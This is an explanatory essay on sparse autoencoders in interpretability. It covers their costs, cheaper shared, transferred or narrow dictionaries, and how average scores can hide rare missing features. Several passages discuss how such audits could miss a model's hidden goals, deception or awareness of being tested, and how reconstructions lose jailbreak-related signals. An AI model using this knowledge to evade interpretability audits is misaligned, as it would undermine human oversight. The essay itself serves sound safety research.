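# What cheaper sparse autoencoders miss: shared, transferred and narrow dictionaries in AI safety audits

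## What is a sparse autoencoder, and why is it tempting to economise on one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can read. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained AI models compute their answers. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied SAEs to a small language model in late 2023, and OpenAI and Google applied them to much larger models in 2024. The method interests people who examine models for dangerous or hidden behaviour, because an SAE might reveal a concept that a model uses but never mentions in its output. But training SAEs can take a lot of computation, because researchers normally train one for every layer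 of the model, and the full set can have more parameters (adjustable numbers) than the model itself.

### Activations, features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for that token, called the activation. The length of this list is the model's dimension. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and a dimension of 4,096.

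Almost all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer reads the activation it receives, computes something and adds the result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a direction one layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Activations at neighbouring layers therefore have much in common.

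A feature is a property or concept that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French". Most work with SAEs assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is roughly a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. This assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, fits many cases, though Shi and colleagues also review curved representations that no single direction captures.

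SAEs are needed because neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Shu and colleagues cite one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how a single number h can carry two features, each either on or off. The first feature raises h by 1 and the second lowers it by 1, so h is 1 when only the first is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because they cancel and h is again 0. If each feature is on for a fraction p of tokens, independently of the other, this happens for p² of them. With p at one in a hundred, that is one token in ten thousand, and treating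 positive and negative values separately recovers 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 99%, of each feature's variance. The best purely linear method recovers half, however rare the features are. Packing features together therefore loses little information when they are rare, but recovering them accurately takes a method that can apply a cut-off.

### How an SAE takes an activation apart

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation x into a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

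z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are learned weight matrices, b and c are learned constant offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each entry of z is the value of one latent, a unit of the SAE. Each latent has a corresponding column of D, which is a direction in activation space, and the rebuilt activation x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, weighted by their values in z. The set of directions is called the dictionary. Its width is the number of latents, usually many times the dimension of x, because under superposition the model represents more features than x has dimensions.

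Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity by adding up the values of the latents and multiplying the sum by a constant λ. Without this penalty, an SAE could reconstruct activations very well with most of its latents on, but it would have disentangled nothing. If λ is too high, too few latents turn on and the reconstruction loses information, so whoever trains the SAE has to choose a value in between.

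None of this guarantees that a latent matches a feature of the model. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which is convenient but risks confusing the two. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Google's latest open collection of SAEs, uses "latent" for the learned direction to distinguish it from the concept that the model is supposed to contain.

The penalty on z has a side effect: it pushes the values of active latents towards zero even where the SAE has picked the right ones. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, avoid this with the TopK rule. The encoder computes a score for every latent, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

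z = TopK(E(x − c))

The number of active latents is now set in advance, so the penalty is no longer needed and the loss is just the squared error. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) uses Pythia-160M, a small research model of dimension 768. The paper's SAEs have 16 × 768 = 12,288 latents and keep 128 of them active on each token, about 1%. A latent stays at zero whenever 128 others score higher. Google's recent SAEs use another rule, JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold and lets the number of active latents vary from token to token.

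Some latents stop firing during training and barely learn afterwards. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. An autoencoder's stated width includes both dead and live latents.

Two scores dominate the evaluation of SAEs. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the squared error with the variance of the activations:

FVU = ‖x − x̂‖² / Var(x)

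A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and an SAE that always output the average activation would have an FVU of 1. Some papers, such as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), instead report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU. The formula behind a number is worth checking, because definitions can differ even within a paper. Ghilardi and colleagues define FVU with squares in their main text but print it without them in an appendix. An FVU of 0.09 would become 0.3 under the unsquared formula.

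FVU treats every part of the activation alike, whether or not the model uses it. The other score, the cross-entropy increase, measures the effect on the model's output. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts the next token, and is the average of −log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Researchers run the model twice, once unchanged and once with the activation at a chosen layer replaced by the SAE's reconstruction, and compare the cross-entropy of the two runs. McDougall and colleagues report the difference itself, while Ghilardi and colleagues report it as a percentage of the original value. For a rise from 3.00 to 3.18, the first method gives 0.18 and the second gives 6%.

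Researchers usually report FVU and the cross-entropy increase as averages over fairly ordinary text. He et al. test on held-out pages from the educational web text they trained on, and Ghilardi et al. test on a million tokens of the Pile, a large general collection also used to train the Pythia models.

### What a full set costs

Ghilardi and colleagues use the example of a dictionary for one layer of Llama-3.1 8B that is 32 times as wide as the model's dimension of 4,096. It has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 latents. Each latent needs 4,096 weights in the encoder and another 4,096 in the decoder, so the two matrices hold 4,096² × 32 × 2, or about 1.07 billion parameters. The Llama layer itself has roughly 0.22 billion. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long review of the field, notes that dictionaries typically have more parameters at a layer than the model does. SAEs for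 all 32 layers would have about 34 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the model they are meant to explain.

Ghilardi and colleagues split the cost of training into two terms. The first, A, is the cost of running the model over the training text to collect activations. One pass yields the activations of every layer, so A comes up only once. The second, T, is the cost of training one SAE on them. For a model with L layers the total is

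A + LT

Their published totals for Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, are enough to work out both terms. With a billion tokens of text and dictionaries 16 times the model's dimension, A is about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and T about 0.67 × 10¹⁸. Training one SAE therefore takes less compute than the pass through the model, but training one for every layer takes more, and LT makes up 86% of the total.

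*Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), a paper that uses SAEs to choose training data, reports training one on a single layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. At 64 times the model's dimension, training took 29 hours on four A100 processors, or 116 GPU-hours, which probably includes some of A. At that rate, SAEs for all 28 layers would need about 3,200 GPU-hours. Such estimates are rough, since an SAE on a different model of similar size, with the same text and the same multiple, took 352 GPU-hours.

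The compute needed to train a dictionary depends heavily on its width. A dictionary twice as wide needs about twice the arithmetic for each token, and it also needs more tokens before it stops improving. Gao and colleagues found that this number of tokens grows with width to the power 0.6 for GPT-2 small and 0.65 for GPT-4. Together, these effects mean that a dictionary four times as wide takes nine or ten times as much compute to train fully, ignoring programming tricks that skip inactive latents.

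L can also be larger than the number of layers. Google and Alibaba both train SAEs at three places in each layer: on the output of the attention step (which moves information between tokens), on the output of the small network that follows it, and on the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes Google's first collection, which has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total. The collection took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the same effort used about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. A pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes, so A is also a burden, for storage if not for computation.

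Even well-funded groups therefore limit what they train. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but it offers its widest single-layer dictionaries, with about a million latents, at only four layers of each model. He and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of the two smaller Qwen3 models in their study, but for the 8-billion-parameter version they covered only the residual stream in the first nine of 36 layers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, describes cost as a major barrier to wider use because SAEs have to be trained from scratch for every layer.

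Then someone has to work out what the latents mean, which A + LT leaves out. Nobody can interpret millions of latents by hand, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses other language models. One model is given 40 snippets of text on which a latent fires and writes a short description of the latent. A second model is then tested on fresh snippets using that description. In a test called detection, it predicts which snippets make the latent fire. In another, called fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a snippet are the ones on which the latent fires. The description is probably good if the second model does well on these tests.

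Writing the descriptions costs only about 200 dollars per million latents. Checking them costs more. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge, detection costs 588 dollars per 100,000 latents and fuzzing costs 676. For the 4.2 million latents in the 32 dictionaries of the Llama example, the descriptions would cost about 840 dollars and the two checks together about 53,000. Using a stronger commercial model as the judge would multiply the cost of checking by about nine. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline and reports a cost of about 50 dollars for 540 latents, including 45 dollars for checking. That is about nine cents per latent, compared with just over one cent at the Llama-judge prices above.

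### Three ways to pay less

One SAE can serve several layers. To train Group-SAEs, Ghilardi and colleagues divide the L layers into G groups of neighbours and train one SAE per group, taking each training activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group. Each SAE is still trained on as many activations as before, so T does not change and the total becomes A + GT. On the Pythia-1B figures, going from 16 dictionaries to 8 would save 43% of the compute, rather than half, because A remains. The number of latents to label would fall by half. The argument for sharing is that a direction can stay in the residual stream's running total for several layers, in which case separate SAEs will learn it several times.

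Researchers can also use transferred initialization. Instead of starting from random weights, they copy the weights of an SAE from another layer or another model and train them a little further. There are still L dictionaries, but training most of them takes a smaller amount, T′. If one SAE gets full training and the rest start as copies of it, the total is A + T + (L − 1)T′. McDougall and colleagues made their SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by starting from the SAEs for the base versions, which have not been trained for conversation. Labelling takes as much work as before, unless researchers trust the old labels to fit the new latents.

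The simplest way to save is to train a smaller dictionary at every layer, which reduces T and leaves L unchanged. With a fixed amount of training text, halving the width roughly halves T, so the total compute is about A + LT/2. Sharing full-width dictionaries between pairs of layers gives the same total, so Ghilardi and colleagues compare the two methods at equal compute. If each SAE is instead trained until it stops improving, halving the width saves more than half of T, because a narrower dictionary reaches that point on fewer tokens. The amount of labelling falls in proportion to the width.

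### Blind spots

Leaving some layers without an SAE, as He and colleagues did with the largest of their Qwen models, also saves money, and the gap is obvious. A shared, transferred or smaller dictionary looks complete because it has labelled latents at every layer and respectable average scores, so whatever it lacks is hidden.

A blind spot is a computation in the model that the dictionary leaves out, merges with another or assigns to the wrong layer, when the usual scores don't show the problem. Suppose a model has a feature for "this conversation is a test". If the dictionary has no latent for it, the feature's direction ends up in the reconstruction error, x − x̂, which has no labels. Or the dictionary may have one latent that fires both for tests of the model and for school exams, with a label that mentions only exams because they are far more common in the text. Or a latent that several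 layers share may fire from layer 10 onwards, on something similar, although the model does not form the feature until layer 13. An auditor who wants to know what produced the feature, or who tries to switch it off, will then be working at the wrong layer.

Dictionaries trained without any economies also miss things. An SAE at one layer captures only what is present at that layer, as Shi and colleagues stress, so it can give a partial picture of a feature that several layers build up together. McDougall and colleagues have the resources to train more SAEs than almost anyone, but they still list as an open problem how much their dictionaries miss and how much that matters in practice. For each economy, we need to work out how much more it causes a dictionary to miss, and whether the additional losses are the kind of feature an auditor cares about.

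In a safety audit, auditors would need some latent in the dictionary to fire if the model has a hidden goal or is planning to deceive. That latent would need a recognisable label and would have to be at the layer where the relevant computation happens. Auditors would also need some reason to believe that the model is doing neither when no such latent fires, because the result would be the same if the dictionary had no latent for that behaviour.

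## Can a good reconstruction score hide a missing feature?

A good reconstruction score can easily hide a missing feature if the feature is rare. FVU and the cross-entropy increase are averages, so a feature that appears on very few tokens has very little effect on either, however much it matters on those tokens.

### The arithmetic of a rare feature

Suppose that a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, and that it carries a share s of the activation's variance when it does. A dictionary with no latent for this feature loses about s on those tokens and nothing on the others, so the average over all tokens goes up by

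increase in FVU ≈ p × s

If the feature fires on one token in a million and carries a tenth of the variance on that token, losing it raises FVU by 0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0000001. Papers on SAEs usually give FVU to two or three decimal places. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained the same SAE three times with different random seeds, and its explained variance differed between runs by about 0.001, which is ten thousand times the effect of losing the feature.

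The formula overestimates the increase. It treats the feature's direction as separate from all the others, but in practice neighbouring latents will rebuild part of it, and a TopK SAE will use the freed slot for another latent.

Suppose a shared dictionary's FVU is 0.01 higher than that of separate SAEs for each layer. The shared dictionary might have kept every feature but rebuilt common ones a little less precisely, or it might have dropped 100,000 features of the kind above. We can't tell which from FVU alone. The test set may also be too small to include such a feature. Ghilardi and colleagues used a million tokens, in which the feature would appear once on average and would have a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

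Cross-entropy works the same way. If losing the feature raises the model's loss by d on the tokens it affects, the average rises by p × d. If the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.9 with the feature and 0.009 without it, d is log(100), or about 4.6, and the average rises by 0.0000046. Losing the feature can also affect later tokens, because attention carries information forward. But even if the loss rose by d on a hundred tokens each time, the average would rise by less than 0.0005, which rounds to zero at three decimal places. The value of d may also be tiny on the text researchers use for testing, because a feature for "this conversation is a test" does little to help the model predict an educational web page.

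Many papers turn the cross-entropy increase into a percentage by comparing it with the increase from setting the whole activation to zero. Zeroing the activation raises cross-entropy so much that even poor reconstructions score well. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents, scored 98.2% on GPT-4, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

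The training loss is also an average. A latent for the one-in-a-million feature would barely lower it, so training will usually use that latent for something that lowers the loss more. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tried a different loss, which gives extra weight to the examples an SAE reconstructs worst. The resulting SAE was better on rare tokens, but its average error was slightly higher. Choosing between the two SAEs by FVU would therefore have meant picking the one that was worse on rare tokens.

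In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on educational web text, using activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B. It explained 0.719 of the variance on general text but only 0.455 on Russian text. They then trained a second SAE, with 1,024 latents, to predict what the first one failed to reconstruct on Russian text. Using both SAEs together raised explained variance on Russian to 0.725 and lowered cross-entropy from 4.716 to 2.060. On general text, explained variance stayed at 0.719 and cross-entropy at 2.385, so the general scores did not reflect the large improvement on Russian.

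### What the error contains

Features that an SAE misses end up in its reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined these errors in 329 public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found a good deal of structure, not just noise.

They first looked for the matrix B that makes Bx as close as possible to the error, where x is the original activation. This should work if the error is a sum of features that the dictionary lacks and their directions overlap little, because a linear map can then read those features off x. Depending on the width and sparsity of the SAE, the best B accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, and a linear formula accounted for 70% to 95% of its variance. Wider and narrower SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

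The part that no linear map recovers behaves differently as dictionaries grow. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, Engels and colleagues fit total FVU with the curve

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × W^(−0.317)

where W is the width. This gives about 0.31 for 16,000 latents and 0.22 for a million. The nonlinear part stays at about 0.12 throughout. Engels and colleagues attribute the part that shrinks to features that a wider dictionary would learn. On the fitted curve, those absent features make up about 40% of the error at 16,000 latents and 15% at a million. The remaining 0.06 or so is linear error that no width removes. All this rests on the trends continuing, and at some other layers the nonlinear part does fall a little with width. The shares also measure variance, so they tell us little about how many features are absent: by the p × s rule, even 0.001 of FVU has room for ten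 thousand very rare ones.

Engels and colleagues argue that the nonlinear part of the error contains fewer features not yet captured by a latent. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear part reached an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the linear part. Automated descriptions of its latents were also about five percentage points less accurate. These modest differences support the distinction but don't settle what the nonlinear part is. A better method of choosing and weighting latents, applied after training, barely reduced the nonlinear part.

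When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. But a variant called the residualized SAE preserves predictions better than an ordinary SAE, even though it explains less variance.

Later work suggests that the error contains information an auditor could use. One example is the second SAE in the Russian experiment, which Koriagin and colleagues trained to predict only the error. A more worrying example comes from Google DeepMind. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, some of which contained jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its rules). They used labelled examples to train linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from an activation. A probe on the original activations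 was almost perfect, even on datasets and jailbreaks that were not in its training data.

Smith and colleagues then gave the probe the SAE's reconstruction instead. On test prompts like those in training, the probe's score fell by 0.0018, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On unfamiliar prompts it fell by 0.048, about 27 times as much. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced that drop to 0.039. So the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar prompts would hardly have shown the loss.

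*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for evidence in a model's activations that a given document was used to fine-tune it, meaning to train it further for a particular purpose. Across ten combinations of model and SAE, detectors found more of this evidence in the error than in the reconstruction. Simpler explanations tested in the paper, such as the length of the document or the words in it, did not account for the result.

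None of these detectors turns the error into a readable list of features. Training a probe takes labelled examples, so somebody has to suspect the property first. A large error on a token may mean the dictionary lacks something, but *Decoding Dark Matter* points out that the error doesn't distinguish one rare feature from another.

### Good scores from random directions

Nobody knows all the true features of a real language model, so nobody can count how many an SAE misses. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so the dictionary had as many latents as there were true features.

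In the more realistic version of the experiment, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Almost all the features they recovered were among the more frequent ones.

Korznikov and colleagues spread the features' firing frequencies evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the rarer half, 1,600 features, accounts for only about 0.7% of all firings. Adding up p × s over those features shows that an SAE could leave out all of them and lose less than 0.01 of explained variance.

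SAEs can also miss features that aren't rare. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, but a BatchTopK SAE, which shares out the active places across a batch of tokens, recovered three out of 3,200. It still explained about 67% of the variance, because training had found other directions that together rebuilt the activations fairly well. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an infinitely wide SAE with a single latent active could reconstruct everything perfectly by having one latent for every possible activation, but its dictionary would have no structure.

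I don't think auditors should apply the 7–9% figure to real models. The artificial data has 20 active features in 100 dimensions, which is more crowded than the real activations in the same paper, where 160 latents share 2,304 dimensions. The artificial features also fire independently, though the same designs showed a similar gap on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features.

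For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions that they had partly prevented from learning. One had random decoder directions that stayed fixed throughout training. Another had a fixed random encoder, so that chance largely determined which text would make each latent fire. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

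They scored each on more than reconstruction. In a probing test, they picked the one latent that best separated texts with some property, such as being in a certain language, from texts without it. In an editing test, they changed latents in order to alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 latents active:

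| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing scores are probably the least surprising, because a few of the 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any property by chance.

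Trained SAEs reconstruct better than the baselines, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match them is too strong for reconstruction. The best baseline has an FVU of 0.215, against 0.148 for trained SAEs, which is 45% more error. Trained SAEs were significantly ahead on explained variance in all 30 comparisons across layers and models. They were also significantly ahead in 41 of the 60 comparisons on editing and on probing with one latent, although often by a small margin.

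The version that does best is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have one of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, and its encoder is free to learn. But raising the minimum similarity to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.681, so the result doesn't depend entirely on this freedom. The results therefore support a narrower claim, that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that the individual latents match the model's features.

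Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to the paper. Its conclusion describes the findings as a criticism of evaluation methods, not "a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### Why automated interpretability scores don't fill the gap

Automated interpretability scores measure how well the latents in a dictionary can be described, so they don't show which features the dictionary is missing. Deleting a thousand latents at random would leave the expected average score of the rest unchanged, and deleting the thousand with the worst descriptions would raise it.

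The samples are also small. Korznikov and colleagues graded 200 latents per SAE, after excluding dead ones. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated interpretation goes wrong, gives a typical dictionary size of 16,384 to 262,144 latents, so a sample of 200 covers 0.08% to 1.2% of the latents. On real activations, the BatchTopK SAE whose decoder was kept near its random initialization scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one.

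Even for a latent in the sample, a high score can hide a second meaning. If tests of the model account for one in a thousand firings of the latent that also fires for school exams, a check of 50 randomly chosen snippets on which it fires has only about a 5% chance of including one, so the label "exams" will usually pass. Gao and colleagues describe a related problem with an earlier scoring method, which rewarded descriptions for covering a latent's firings more than it penalised them for being too broad. A latent that fired on "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" got a high score with a description that covered every "stop".

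Averaging interpretability scores over latents can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE in which most latents respond to particular pairs of words, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does all the reconstruction. Its average interpretability score would be excellent. They recommend also reporting an average that weights each latent by how often it fires. This would reveal the problem, but it gives almost no weight to a latent that fires once in a million tokens, so it doesn't help with rare features.

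High scores can also come from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the results and graded 100 latents from each. Scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), but the gap was wider in the smallest. A random network still preserves information about its input token, so an SAE can find latents that fire on a single word, which are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues could tell the models apart by the variety of tokens on which each latent fires, which increased through the layers of the trained models but not of the random ones.

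One reply to this paper, in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, accepts the results but attributes them partly to the scoring method. (The salmon was a dead fish in which a brain scan appeared to show activity.) The reply also points out that the sampled latents from the random model all responded to single tokens. The reply seems right, and Heap and colleagues say something close to it themselves. They don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more, and they call the usual metrics "useful but insufficient proxies".

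### What the scores are good for

These scores are worth keeping for practical reasons. FVU takes one pass through the model and a subtraction, it needs no labels, and anyone can repeat the measurement on the same text. It also helps indicate the average effect on predictions. When Gao and colleagues varied width and held the number of active latents fixed, squared error and the cross-entropy increase followed a smooth curve together. An SAE with a poor FVU is probably bad for most purposes, which is useful to know before generating descriptions of its latents.

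Large failures do show up in the scores. Fixing the decoder at random directions cut explained variance from 0.85 to 0.57. When Heap and colleagues, as a control, gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the interpretability scores fell to around chance. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used FVU as a safeguard for image models. Its method changes a model's activations through an SAE to improve its classifications, which can do harm on unfamiliar images. The method left the model unchanged where FVU was high, and this brought performance back towards that of the unmodified model when the changes were harmful.

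FVU can also reveal a missing group of features if the test text contains enough of them. The SAE that scored 0.719 on general text scored 0.455 when Koriagin and colleagues tested it on Russian. They knew to try Russian and had plenty of Russian text, but an auditor looking for a hidden goal may not know what kind of text would reveal it or have enough of that text.

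## How much do features change from layer to layer?

Shared and transferred dictionaries both rely on neighbouring layers holding nearly the same information. The residual stream makes this plausible, but the two methods require different kinds of similarity. A shared SAE has one fixed direction for each latent, so it works best if features keep their directions across layers. A transferred SAE can adjust its directions during further training, so it only needs a starting point that is close enough. Either method could work less well if there is cross-layer drift, a change from one layer to the next in the set of features present and in each feature's direction.

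The simplest test compares whole activations. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) measured the cosine similarity between each token's activations at adjacent layers, after subtracting each layer's average activation. Adjacent layers were fairly similar, more so in larger models, but features could still change a good deal. At a cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, the part of the later activation perpendicular to the earlier one accounts for 1 − 0.95², or about 10%, of its squared length. If 100 features contributed equally to the activation, that would be enough for about ten new ones.

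### One dictionary for every layer

To see whether individual features persist across layers, Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE, which they call a multi-layer SAE, on the residual stream at every layer of a model. Each token supplies one training example per layer, and nothing in the input marks which layer an example came from. They trained these SAEs on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the main experiments, the dictionary was 64 times as wide as the model's dimension, with 32 latents active for each activation.

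On a single prompt, most latents were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at many layers. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on for the rest of the model, as it would if its feature simply remained in the residual stream.

Lawson and colleagues measure this using the variance of the layer number at which a latent fires. They first pool all the tokens on which a latent fires and divide the variance of its layer number by the variance for all latents together. A high ratio means that a typical latent fires at many layers. They then divide the variance within a single token by the pooled variance for the same latent. A low ratio means that, on any one token, the latent fires in only a narrow range of layers.

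Suppose a model has ten layers and its latents, taken together, fire equally at all of them, so the layer number has a variance of 8.25. One latent fires on two tokens, at layers 3 and 4 on the first and layers 7 and 8 on the second, always with the same strength. Pooled over both tokens, its layer number has a variance of 4.25, which is 52% of 8.25. Within either token, the variance is only 0.25, or 6% of 4.25.

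The real results closely resemble this example. The pooled ratio was 54% to 88%, depending on the model, and the single-token ratio was roughly 1% to 10%.

I think the second figure is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that a latent is active at one layer per token. The latent in the example is active at two layers. Pythia-1.4B has 24 layers, so a latent spread evenly over all of them would have a variance of about 48. Five per cent of that is 2.4, about the variance of a run of five or six neighbouring layers. Plots for one short prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave", are more direct evidence for a single layer. The difference matters for sharing because a dictionary shared by a few neighbouring layers suits a latent that stays active for five layers, but not one that lasts for a single layer.

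A latent might switch off after a layer or two because the model has removed the feature, or because the feature's direction has changed so that another latent now fits it better. The feature may also be unchanged, but its latent's score is no longer among the 32 highest.

Lawson and colleagues tested the second explanation with a tuned lens, a set of linear maps, one for each layer, that translate activations into the form used at the final layer. They applied the map before the encoder and reversed it after the decoder. If the model were re-expressing the same information in new directions at each layer, the lens should have made latents active at more layers. But the pooled ratio fell to between 37% and 41% across the dictionary widths they tried. The single-token ratio did rise, so latents were active at somewhat more layers for a given token, but the overall pattern barely changed. A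 change of direction shared by the whole space therefore seems to explain only a little of the drift, though individual features could still change direction separately.

They also looked for several versions of the same latent, each used at different layers. Such copies would have similar decoder directions, but very similar pairs were only slightly more common than among random vectors, and far rarer than in a control set of deliberately noisy copies.

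It is less certain that latents spread over more layers in larger models. The variance ratio broadly supports this for the Pythia models, but a simpler measure, the share of layers at which a latent fires on at least 10,000 of the 10 million tokens, does not increase with model size.

Training a multi-layer SAE takes about as much compute as training a separate SAE of the same width for each layer on the same text, because it processes one activation per layer for every token. Unlike a Group-SAE, it therefore saves no training compute, but it has fewer parameters and fewer features to label. Its average reconstruction was comparable to that of single-layer SAEs, although each single-layer SAE did best on its own layer.

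### Tracing latents between separate dictionaries

Researchers can also train a separate SAE at each layer and look for corresponding latents across layers. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, using SAEs with 24,576 latents each. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and correlated each latent's activity with that of every latent at the next layer. They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with some latent at the next layer was at least 0.95.

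By this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. These figures depend on the threshold, which the researchers chose by reading pairs of descriptions and judging whether they meant the same thing. With a lower threshold, more latents would count as passed through.

Some latents persist across layers. One that fires on words for panic has a close counterpart at each of the first six layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Others look like combinations of earlier latents. A latent for Estonia at layer 2 almost never fires unless two latents at layer 1 are both on, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Others become more specialised. A latent at layer 2 responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, while a related latent at layer 4 responds mainly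 to evidence in court.

A latent might also seem to disappear because the next SAE failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues checked for this by looking for the missing latents' directions in the next layer's reconstruction error, and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features had split or merged. But they searched only along the old directions, so they would have missed a feature whose direction had changed.

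*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) matched latents across layers by their SAE weights instead of their activity. It used Google's SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which have about 16,000 latents per layer, and paired latents at different layers one to one so that the total difference between the paired weights was as small as possible. A language model then judged whether the descriptions of each pair had the same meaning. Almost none did in the first layers, but more did after layer 10. For latents starting at layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity faded gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

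The poor result in early layers may come partly from the SAEs. The average number of active latents ranged from 59 to 141 over the first five layers, and matching improved when Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs whose averages were more similar. One-to-one pairing also matches every latent to another, even when no good match exists. It can't represent one latent splitting into two, and Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't match one-to-one.

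Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, asked where each latent comes from. For each latent at a layer's output, they found the latent with the closest direction in each of three places: the previous layer's residual stream, the attention step and the small network that follows it. They then checked which of these three were active on the same token. If only the one in the previous residual stream was active, the feature was probably inherited. If only the one in the small network was active, that network had probably created the feature.

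The largest group of latents had no active predecessor. Laptev and colleagues call this group "From nowhere" and suggest that it may reflect sporadic firing or matching errors, so these latents may not all be new features. Among the remaining latents, the share that came from the residual stream alone began to rise around layer 16 of 26, and the share created by the small network fell after layer 18. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern.

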